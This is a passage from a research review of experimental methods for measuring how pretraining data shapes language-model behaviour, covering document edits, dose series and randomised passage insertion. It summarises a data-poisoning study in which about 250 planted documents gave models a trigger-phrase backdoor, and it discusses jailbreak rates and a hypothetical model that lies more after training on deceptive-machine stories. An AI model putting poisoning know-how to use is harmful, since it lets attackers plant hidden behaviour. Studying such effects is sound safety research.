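Removing documents that contained both of a fact's terms suppressed learning of that fact, and adding such documents promoted it, while learning of other facts did not change. This is good evidence that these documents help a model learn the fact. The particular pair of terms seems to matter, because replacing the documents with ones that expressed the same relation between other names had about the same effect as replacing them with unrelated text. General exposure to sentences about capitals therefore doesn't explain the result.

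The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned from the co-occurrence itself or from sentences that state the fact, because the edit removed both. Nadkarni and colleagues sampled the matched documents from all their experiments on knowledge and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained enough information to answer the question. Between 10 and 61 per cent did, depending on the test and the matching method. Deleting only the sentences that state a fact, and leaving both names in the document, would help separate the two explanations.

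The smaller edit estimates the effect of the latest co-occurrences, given all the earlier ones, so the accuracy that remained after it isn't evidence that co-occurrence matters little. The resumed models had already trained on 1,500 to 3,000 steps of text, which probably included many of the same pairs. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training of earlier OLMo models and inserted passages about invented entities, in some runs ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The probability of the correct answer jumped after each exposure and then partly fell back, so the gains accumulated. A model that first gets a fact right at step 2,000 may therefore have been close to getting it right at step 1,500.

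The larger edit had a clearer result but is harder to interpret. To suppress the fact that the economist Marc Lavoie is a citizen of Canada, Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace every document that mentioned Canada. This removed the co-occurrences, the direct statements, any indirect clues and a lot of practice at predicting the word "Canada". They conclude that the documents mentioning the entities cause the learning. That is probably right, but it does little to narrow down the cause when those documents make up as much as half of the text.

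The stable accuracy on other facts is evidence against general damage to the model. More than 900 of the ParaRel facts are about which country something is in, so target facts and other facts must often share an answer. But the other facts are a weaker control than they look, because the model had already learned some of them from earlier text, and its accuracy on the rest could hardly fall. Replacing the same number of random documents would be a better check.

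### Swapping pronouns

Biderman and colleagues had resumed training on edited text two years earlier, to study gender bias in Pythia. They took checkpoints of four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 21 billion tokens (7 per cent) of training left, and repeated the rest of training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this for the last 21 per cent of training.

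The swap reduced bias on two tests at every model size. On WinoBias, which checks whether a model links occupations with the stereotyped pronoun, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Performance on Lambada hardly changed.

The swap's effect on the models is less clear. It changed pronouns throughout the edited data, not only near occupations, so the models may have come to favour "she" in general. That alone would lower a score that counts how often a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun, because the model would give fewer stereotyped answers for occupations associated with men.

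Nadkarni and colleagues' version deals with part of this problem. They asked OLMo 2 which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Because the sentence supplies the pronoun, a general preference for "she" would not directly help the model answer. They selected sentence pairs for which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. They did this separately for professions associated with men and with women.

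These edits touched 4.5 to 12.1 per cent of documents but at most 0.7 per cent of tokens. Bias fell in both models and for both groups of professions. It fell more in the 1B model, which was more biased to begin with. The edit leaves the topic and nearly all the wording intact, so it identifies the cause more precisely than replacing whole documents. It still applies to every stereotyped pronoun in a matching document, including those that refer to someone other than the developer or designer. The evidence is also more limited for the 7B model, with only 29 sentence pairs for one group and 18 for the other.

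### Retrieved documents for exam questions

Many exam questions have no obvious pair of names to search for. For three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. DPR compares numerical representations of meaning. The query contained both the question and the correct answer. For each question the model had just learned, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents with low-ranked ones from the next stretch. Accuracy on the target questions, in per cent, averaged over three runs, was:

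| Model and test | Original text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

BM25 and DPR both found documents that contributed to learning, but accuracy stayed well above the baseline, as it had in the smaller edit for ParaRel. BM25 had the larger effect throughout. GPT-5 also rated BM25's matches as more relevant, which may explain the difference. However, the BM25 edits replaced more text. For SciQ in the 7B model, they replaced 26.0 per cent of tokens, compared with 14.3 per cent for DPR.

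Adding matched documents generally raised accuracy on questions that the models would otherwise have learned later. When BM25 was used to match documents, the 7B model's accuracy on such SciQ questions rose from 11.9 to 59.4 per cent. For the 1B model, adding documents matched by DPR made no clear difference on MMLU or OpenBookQA.

### Identical reruns that differ

Nadkarni and colleagues chose these questions because the model had answered all of them correctly at that checkpoint. Yet when they repeated the stretch from the same weights, with the same text in the same order, accuracy averaged only 78 to 90 per cent (the column for the original text). They attribute such differences to noise from distributing the training across GPUs.

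The noise comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each result is rounded down. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that differences in memory delays can change the order of operations. *DASH* (2026) repeated an identical gradient calculation for attention, a central operation in language models, and found differences of up to a few ten-thousandths. Such differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

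Ignoring this noise would greatly overstate the edit's effect. On OpenBookQA, the 7B model scored 65.3 per cent after the BM25 edit. That is 34.7 points below the original checkpoint's 100 per cent, but only 12.7 points below the unedited reruns' 78.0 per cent. The other 22 points come from selecting questions that one run happened to get right. The right comparison is therefore between repeated edited runs and repeated unedited ones, as Nadkarni and colleagues did.

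Software that fixes the order in which numbers are added can remove the differences between reruns. *DASH* reports no deviation with such software, though *Optimistic Verifiable Training* notes that different types of GPU can still produce different results. Speck and Shepard's training runs were bit-identical until the step at which they inserted a passage. Even with perfect reproducibility, a single pair of runs isn't enough, because any edit slightly changes the numbers computed in training, and so even an irrelevant edit could change the rest of the run. A researcher with reproducible software could measure this effect by repeating the edit with different replacement documents.

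Runs resumed from the same checkpoint also share all their earlier training, so these results describe one 1B model and one 7B model rather than an average over seeds.

### One window, early in training

According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7B model's main pretraining stage covered 3.9 trillion tokens. A stretch of 150 steps is about 630 million tokens, or one six-thousandth of that. Nadkarni and colleagues made all their edits within the first 1 per cent of training and measured the effects as soon as each stretch ended.

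Later training may erase the effects of inserted data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted the questions and answers from four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data at an intermediate checkpoint of the first OLMo 7B model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 87 per cent of the gain had disappeared.

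Part of the reason may be weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate at a step and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by

1 − γλ

Over hundreds of thousands of steps, the product of these factors can approach zero. Bordt and colleagues calculate that it did so for the updates from the first 40 per cent of OLMo 7B's training, and conclude that the model had probably forgotten the examples from that period.

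An early edit can still matter because it changes the weights that all later learning builds on. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that training on abstract data produced lasting gains when it came before ordinary text, but not when it came after. Heavily repeated data can also have a lasting effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting of benchmark questions but still found a statistically significant effect for those repeated 144 times.

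The timing of an edit can reverse its effect. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 million parameters, which learned to continue patterns that had appeared earlier in a passage. In separate runs with the same initial parameters and data order, they gave tokens in such patterns four times the usual weight for 500 steps. This delayed or disrupted the learning when done near the start of training, but sped it up when begun at step 4,000 or 5,000. A null or negative result from one window is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the same text at other points in training.

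Biderman and colleagues edited data from the end of training, so their results apply to the finished base models. If the edit comes earlier, a researcher could continue the edited and unedited runs on identical text and check whether the difference in behaviour persists.

Finding the effect on an assistant also requires post-training both versions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a shortcut they call grafting. They train the base model on additional documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the existing assistant:

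θ_assistant + (θ_edited base − θ_base)

where θ stands for a model's weights. In their comparison with a model that they trained on the documents and then instruction-tuned, grafting came closer on several measures than training the assistant directly on the documents. But the shortcut assumes that post-training would have changed the edited base model in the same way as the original, so it can miss any effect that depends on how post-training responds to the edit.

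## Adding content at graded doses

In a dose series, the researcher trains models on several corpora that contain increasing amounts of the content, often starting from none. An experiment that removes or edits text usually compares only two corpora, one with the content and one with less of it.

### What more doses add

Suppose a model trained on no stories about deceptive machines lies on 4 per cent of prompts, and one trained on a corpus made up of 10 per cent such stories lies on 14 per cent. A model trained at 1 per cent might lie on 5 per cent of prompts if the effect grows steadily, on 4 per cent if it starts only above some threshold, or on 13 per cent if it levels off early. A developer whose corpus contains 1 per cent such stories needs to know which of these is true, but can't find out from the first two models alone.

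A series of doses also helps rule out chance. If the content has no effect, two single runs will come out in the expected order half the time. Six runs at six doses can come out in 720 orders, so a steady rise across all six would happen by chance one time in 720. This check works poorly for effects that change direction, because noise can easily produce a dip in a short series.

Testing several doses also lets the researcher include amounts close to those in real corpora. These amounts can be large for broad categories. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier on a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The documents it marked as harmful contained 5.5 per cent of the tokens. A narrow theme such as deceptive machines would make up a far smaller share.

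A smooth rise in the behaviour does not show which feature of the added text caused it. If all the added documents are posts from one forum, then insults, slang, short sentences and the layout of forum threads all increase with the dose. Any of them could produce the same curve, and more doses wouldn't separate them. A second series could test the insults by adding posts from the same forum that are similar in style and length but contain no insults. If the behaviour rose just as much, the insults would not be the reason.

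### Less of something else, or more training

Adding content raises the problem of composition that Arnold and colleagues described for the hours of a day. A larger share of one kind of text means either less of the others or more text in total. To make up a share s of the corpus while keeping C tokens of clean text, a researcher has to add

C × s / (1 − s)

tokens. With 75 billion clean tokens, a 25 per cent share needs 25 billion added tokens, which makes the training run a third longer. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the total at 75 billion and remove clean text:

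| Share of added text | Fixed clean text: tokens added | Fixed clean text: extra training | Fixed total: clean tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 billion | 5% | 71.3 billion |
| 10% | 8.3 billion | 11% | 67.5 billion |
| 25% | 25 billion | 33% | 56.3 billion |

The two designs estimate different effects. If the total amount of text is fixed, the researcher estimates the effect of replacing clean text with added text. If the amount of clean text is fixed instead, the estimate is the effect of training on the added text as well as everything else, including any effect of the longer run. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* calls the first kind of effect a relative compositional effect and the second a total compositional effect.

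A third model connects them. Let Y(75) be the behaviour after 75 billion clean tokens, Y(100) after 100 billion clean tokens, and Y(75 + 25X) after 75 billion clean tokens and 25 billion of content X. Then

Y(75 + 25X) − Y(75) = [Y(75 + 25X) − Y(100)] + [Y(100) − Y(75)]

For example, a model trained with X might choose a harmful action on 11 per cent of prompts, compared with 8 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion clean tokens and 10 per cent for one trained on 75 billion. Adding X to the 75 billion clean tokens then raises the rate by 1 percentage point, but using X in place of the extra clean text raises it by 3 points, because training on that extra text lowers the rate by 2. A researcher who made only the first comparison would see little effect.

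Arnold and colleagues think the total effect is probably more important when a whole has more than two parts, because a swap then replaces one part with a combination of all the others. The total effect may suit a developer who is short of data and is deciding whether to keep some doubtful text. The swap is more relevant to a developer with a fixed computing budget, who has to choose between texts.

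Minder and colleagues instead left the harmful documents in their filtered model's training batches but excluded those documents' tokens from the loss, so the model was never trained to predict them. The clean text, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule therefore stayed the same as in the unfiltered run, though the filtered model learned from 5.5 per cent fewer tokens. Excluding a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the harmful documents this way would give a dose series without changing the length of training.

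### 4chan text in OLMo-1B

The clearest example of a dose series shows why it matters whether a study tests the base model or a model after treatment. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to remove later. They began with a tiny transformer that had more features to represent than dimensions, so some features shared directions. Adding more examples of a rare feature reduced the overlap between that feature's direction and the others. If toxicity is similarly rare in a filtered corpus, a model may represent it in a direction that also carries unrelated information, and suppressing it would then damage other abilities.

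To test this on language, they trained OLMo-1B models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds at each dose. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. If C4 stayed at 20.1 billion, those totals put the top share closer to 22 per cent. They describe the highest dose as deliberately exaggerated.

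General ability changed little, with an average score on eight common tests of 51 or 52 per cent at every dose. MMLU accuracy seemed to improve at moderate doses. Longer training could explain this, so Li and colleagues also compared checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan text to 32.8 per cent at the 20 per cent dose, then fell to 31.4 per cent at 25 per cent. These differences could be noise, given how much Magnusson and colleagues' runs of similar size varied, but the results are still useful evidence against a large loss of knowledge.

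The models became steadily better at judging whether a statement was toxic. Li and colleagues also looked for toxicity in the models' internal activations by training a linear classifier, or probe, on each of the 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. On average, the probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than for the one with none (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads in the 25 per cent model had unusually accurate probes. The interval seems to reflect differences between heads rather than between training runs. The comparison used only the lowest and highest doses, so it doesn't show how the representation changed in between.

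They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried fine-tuning on example dialogues and preference tuning. An automatic service scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP):

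| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but after each treatment it was less toxic.

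### Why the sign changes

Write B(s) for the toxicity of a base model trained with a share s of toxic text, and R(s) for the amount by which a treatment reduces it. The treated model's toxicity is

B(s) − R(s)

Increasing the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data raises both toxicity before steering (B) and the reduction from steering (R). On ToxiGen, B was 8.1 points higher in the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text than in the model trained only on C4. Weak steering reduced toxicity by 33.2 points in the model trained with 4chan text and by 5.1 points in the C4 model, so R was 28.1 points higher. After steering, toxicity was therefore 20 points lower in the model trained with 4chan text (8.1 − 28.1 = −20).

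Past a certain dose, the base model's toxicity grows faster than the reduction. With steering, toxicity was lowest at the 10 per cent dose and rose again above it, though it stayed below that of the steered model with no 4chan text. After preference tuning, the ToxiGen scores at doses from 0 to 20 per cent were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. A study that compared only 0 and 20 per cent would have found a benefit but missed the better doses in between. Two seeds per dose are enough to make the large fall convincing, but not to locate the minimum exactly. The gains from ordinary fine-tuning, at most 2 points on ToxiGen, might be due to chance.

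The same strong steering also raised prediction error on ordinary web text more for the 10 per cent model (from 2.62 to 3.23) than for the model trained on C4 alone (from 2.60 to 2.88). This difference doesn't account for the benefit, because weak steering of the 10 per cent model gave lower toxicity on both sets of prompts and lower prediction error (2.65 against 2.72) than medium steering of the C4 model.

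It is less clear that toxicity made the difference. 4chan text is also informal, argumentative and arranged in threads, and the experiment had no comparison series with harmless forum posts. It also had no model trained on extra C4, except for a partial check on MMLU. Longer training on clean text is unlikely to have made the base models more toxic, but it could have helped the treatments work better. The proposed explanation through clearer internal representations fits the probe results, but those results don't show that the change in representation produced the benefit.

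Li and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that some 4chan text can make small models easier to detoxify, which is narrower than the definitive answer they say they give on whether to filter toxic data. They also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 prompts for the C4 model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts is too small to support much of a conclusion about safety beyond toxicity.

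### Pretraining shares in an artificial language

A dose of pretraining text may also change how a model responds to later harmful training. It takes a lot of compute to study emergent misalignment, which Epifano measured after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, in this way because each dose requires a new pretraining run. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used an artificial language instead. Each prompt contains a sequence of coded items, and each task has two valid kinds of answer, variant 1 and variant 2. In one task, variant 1 is the last item in the sequence and variant 2 is the first. They call variant 1 "aligned" and variant 2 "misaligned", although neither is harmful.

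They pretrained four GPT-2 small models from scratch, with variant 2 making up 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 per cent of the examples. The number of training steps was fixed, so more of variant 2 meant less of variant 1. They then fine-tuned every model to give variant 1 answers everywhere. Finally, they trained each one for eight steps on variant 2 answers to one task in one domain (roughly, a topic), and measured how often it gave variant 2 answers across the other combinations of domain and task.

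For the easiest task, the rate of variant 2 answers outside the task and domain used in fine-tuning stayed between 15 and 18 per cent at every pretraining share. For the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7 per cent at the lowest share to 15 per cent at the highest. It also rose from 20 to 37 per cent of the rate on the fine-tuning task and domain, so stronger misalignment there doesn't explain why the misalignment spread more widely.

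The result for the hard task suggests that pretraining can affect how far later misalignment spreads, even after identical alignment training. It comes from one model per share and only two tasks, which differ in kind as well as difficulty. Because the total number of examples was fixed, adding variant 2 meant removing variant 1, and the removal could matter as much as the addition. The model at 100 per cent was trained on no variant 1 answers until fine-tuning. The lowest dose was nearly a third of the examples, so the flat curve for the easy task does not show the effect of much smaller doses. Askin and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pattern holds for natural language.

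### Share of the corpus or number of documents

A dose of 10,000 documents is 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 10 million and 0.01 per cent of a corpus of 100 million. The same dose will have a weaker effect in the larger corpus if the effect depends on the content's share of the corpus, but not if it depends on the number of documents. The same issue arises when a researcher inserts passages into a single training run and wants to apply the result to a larger one.

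The best evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus comes from deliberate data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that included artificial documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the documents' share of the tokens fell from 0.0035 to 0.00016 per cent. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution, but the results were similar when models of one size trained on half or twice as much clean text.

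Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can fail to learn facts until their share of the training text passes a threshold. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies with educational web pages and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. The models recalled almost none of the biographies when these made up 25 per cent of the text or less, but recall improved steadily once the share exceeded 30 per cent. A model trained for 16 times as long at a 20 per cent share still recalled almost none, although it saw each biography about 3,000 times.

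Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces prediction error most. A fact that appears rarely relative to other text is not worth storing, however long training lasts. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact is proportional to

1 / M^(α + 1)

where α describes how quickly prediction error on web text falls as models grow. Larger models therefore learn rarer facts. The theory also implies that a model can learn more from fewer biographies. With 1.28 million of them, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing at shares up to 30 per cent. When the researchers kept only about half of the biographies and repeated each more often, it recalled more than a third of the facts about the people who remained. What mattered was the frequency of each fact, which neither the total share nor the number of different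 documents measures by itself.

The two studies are compatible. The gibberish response is one simple rule tied to a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain, so clean documents hardly compete with it. The biographies contain more than a million separate facts and compete with web text for capacity. A disposition such as deceiving users probably lies somewhere in between. It may take little capacity to learn, but it has to appear in response to ordinary prompts, and much of the corpus shows people responding honestly to similar ones. That is a reason to expect the share to matter, though neither study tested it. A researcher could test it by training one model on the smaller corpus with 10,000 documents added, and two on the larger corpus, one with 10,000 and one with 100,000, which is the same 0.1 per cent share as in the smaller corpus. The number of documents matters if the two models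 given 10,000 behave alike, and the share matters if the two with the same share do.

### Thresholds, saturation and repetition

Both studies found thresholds. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents had no detectable effect, while 250 worked reliably. A null result at one low dose therefore doesn't mean a somewhat higher dose would be harmless, and widely spaced doses can locate a threshold only roughly.

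At higher doses, effects level off. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0 to 60 per cent, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Adding safety examples sharply reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), but raising the share above 5 per cent made little further difference. The same examples hardly affected choices in moral dilemmas at any dose. The dose at which the effect on one behaviour levels off is therefore a poor guide to the dose needed to change another.

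The shape of the dose curve can also change with scale. In the same project, the researchers inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10 per cent of pretraining documents. Compared with ordinary pretraining, this reduced risky choices in the dilemmas by about 2 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 18 points for one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A flat dose curve in small models therefore doesn't rule out an effect in larger ones.

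Researchers who want a high dose of scarce text often have to repeat it. If they have 1 billion tokens of natural text on a subject, making it 10 per cent of a 100-billion-token run takes ten passes over the same documents. Raising the dose then increases exposure to particular sentences as well as to the subject. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of specialised text, repeated a varying number of times, with general web text making up a fifth of each run. Prediction error on unseen text of the same kind first fell with more passes, then rose, which shows that repetition can produce a bend in a curve.

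The best number of passes also depended on model size. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, models with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8, but models with 520 million parameters did better with 8, in all twelve pairs of runs. Wang and Kanamori point out that going from 8 to 16 passes also doubled the general text and the length of training, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of repetition. Even so, when a behaviour levels off or reverses at high doses, the researcher should check whether the model has run out of new documents before concluding that it has learned all it can from the content.

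### From synthetic documents to natural text

Synthetic documents avoid the shortage, but they differ from natural ones. A language model can write a million stories that are explicitly about a machine deceiving its operator, whereas natural documents more often mention the idea in passing, joke about it or argue against it. A study that adds documents about AI, as *Alignment Pretraining* did, therefore estimates the effect of the kind of documents it adds, and 1 per cent of synthetic text may be a much stronger dose than 1 per cent of natural text.

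The form of added content can greatly affect what a model learns. Gu and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia biographies mixed with general text, then added compact versions that listed only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall share of biographical text at 10 per cent. When the compact versions amounted to 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. They also expect thresholds to be less sharp in natural collections, whose contents vary in difficulty. Form also affected adherence to stated values. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, first-person reflections improved adherence, while third-person reflections left it close to that of ordinary pretraining.

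Extrapolating from high doses to low ones is a separate problem, because curves that agree at a high dose can differ at a low one. In the earlier invented example, the model's rate of lying rose by 10 points when stories about deceptive machines made up 10 per cent of its corpus. At least three curves fit that result but give different effects at a natural share of, say, 0.03 per cent. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the natural share adds 0.03 points. If there is a threshold above that share, it adds nothing. If the effect reaches half its maximum at a share of 0.1 per cent, the natural share adds about 2.3 points.

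*A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* found a similar problem in simulations of diet and time use. Simple linear models gave reasonable estimates for small substitutions, but only a model with the correct curve was sure to be accurate for large ones. For pretraining, this favours small changes around the natural amount, such as zero, half, one, two and four times that amount, using natural documents wherever there are enough. The effects will be smaller than at a 10 per cent dose and will take more training runs to detect. Repeating the series with synthetic documents at the same doses would show how much stronger or weaker their effect is than that of natural ones.

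## Randomising inserted documents within one training run

A dose series needs a new training run for every dose. If the outcome belongs to a particular passage, such as whether the model can complete it, a researcher can instead give different passages different doses in the same run. The researcher collects thousands of test passages, removes any copies already in the corpus, and lets a random draw decide whether each one enters the training data zero times, once or many times. After a single training run, the estimated effect of k copies is

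(average score on passages with k copies) − (average score on passages with no copies)

### What the random draw removes

In the earlier invented example of 200 facts, most of the frequent facts were easy and most of the rare ones were hard, which alone produced a 36-point gap in accuracy. If the researcher had chosen the 100 frequent facts at random, each group would have had about 50 easy facts and an expected accuracy of 60 per cent. A researcher who randomises therefore does not have to measure the confounders or defend a list of them.

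Randomisation balances the groups only approximately. With 100 facts in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points, compared with about 1 point for groups of 5,000. Researchers can reduce the imbalance further by measuring difficulty in advance. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used a model trained only on web text to score how predictable excerpts from old books were. It then divided the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced by these scores, and repeated them between 1 and 128 times.

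*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* also compared passages within one run, using difference-in-differences, but it relied on the order in which Pythia's developers had already shuffled them. Researchers who insert passages can also choose how many copies of each to include.

### Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used this design in a suite of open models built to study memorisation. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus. The standard version is web text from DCLM, and the perturbed version is the same text with passages inserted.

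The passages represent three risks:

- For copyright, they include extracts from popular and little-read books, extracts from recent Wikipedia articles, and one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases.
- For privacy, they include invented biographies, court records and chats under random usernames.
- For leaked tests, they include questions and answers from benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag.

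Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 matching documents from the web text and dropped short test items that already appeared in it. They then randomly assigned most passages to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer passages at the highest counts. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. The insertions did not noticeably reduce general ability.

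The table below covers passages from little-read books. It gives the probability that a passage with a given number of copies in the training data has a lower prediction error than a passage with none. A value of 0.5 means no difference. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 1B perturbed | 8B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
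| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

Repetition strengthened memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its values differ from 0.5 only because some groups happened to be slightly easier than others. Given these chance differences, the larger perturbed model's 0.539 for a single copy is little evidence of an effect, but its 0.732 for 16 copies is strong evidence.

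The number of copies needed also depends on the test. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of test questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, cites Hubble to support the view that models need substantial repetition to memorise text word for word.

Only the number of copies was randomised. The 8B models memorised passages from popular books slightly better than those from little-read ones, but popularity was not randomised, so differences in style or subject could explain that gap.

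### Dilution and timing

With the same passages and the same numbers of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the size of the corpus. The two corpus sizes show that dilution weakens memorisation, but they don't establish that relative frequency is all that matters. If it were, 16 copies in the smaller corpus would have the same effect as 80 in the larger one. The comparison also relies on a single run for each corpus size, so the random draw of passages does not rule out other differences between the runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the result was consistent across many kinds of text.

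The number of poisoned documents, by contrast, mattered more than their share of the training data in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. Hubble's passages contain thousands of separate details, so they are more like Gu and colleagues' biographies than like the backdoors.

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and confined each model's insertions to a single half or quarter of training. The model with all its copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the model with all its copies in the last quarter memorised more than the one whose copies were spread throughout. They therefore recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

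Fitting every copy into a quarter of the run also put the copies closer together, so comparing them with the spread-out copies can't separate the effect of timing from that of spacing. Comparing the first quarter with the last avoids this problem. Randomly assigning each passage to a quarter could also have tested timing within a single run.

### When inserted passages affect one another

Random assignment does not prevent interference between passages. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this interference as a central but seldom discussed threat to single-run designs.

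Wei and colleagues checked for interference between the different kinds of insertions by training three more 1B models, each with the insertions for only one of the three risks. The model with all the insertions matched each of these models on the corresponding tests. This is good evidence that, for example, the leaked test questions did not change how well the model memorised biographies on average. The comparison does not rule out interference among passages of the same kind, and Hubble has clear examples of that.

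The ELLie test set checks whether a model understands sentences that leave out words. The standard models answered almost none of its items correctly, but the perturbed models answered more than half correctly even among items with no inserted copies. Many ELLie items share a first sentence, and the random draw had assigned no copies to some items and many copies to others that were nearly identical. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution.

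The perturbed models also predicted unseen biographies better, probably because they had learned the template. WinoGrande, by contrast, is a set of pronoun puzzles that come in pairs with opposite answers. Training on one puzzle of a pair left the models less accurate on the other than on unrelated puzzles they had not seen.

Such spillovers distort the comparison within a model. Suppose a standard model answers 2 per cent of some questions correctly, while a perturbed model answers 52 per cent of those with no copies and 92 per cent of those with 16. The total gain on the inserted questions is

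92 − 2 = (92 − 52) + (52 − 2)

The comparison within the perturbed model measures only the first part, 40 points, and leaves out the 50 points that the other questions also gained. A comparison with a standard twin would include those 50 points, but it requires a second run. Giving all the items in a related group the same number of copies would also reduce the problem.

### Ten experiments in one run

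In *Train Once, Answer All*, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk extended the approach from sets of passages to whole experiments. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments running at once, which together changed 1.8 per cent of the text. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters in the same way. The main results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

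| Experiment | Change to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
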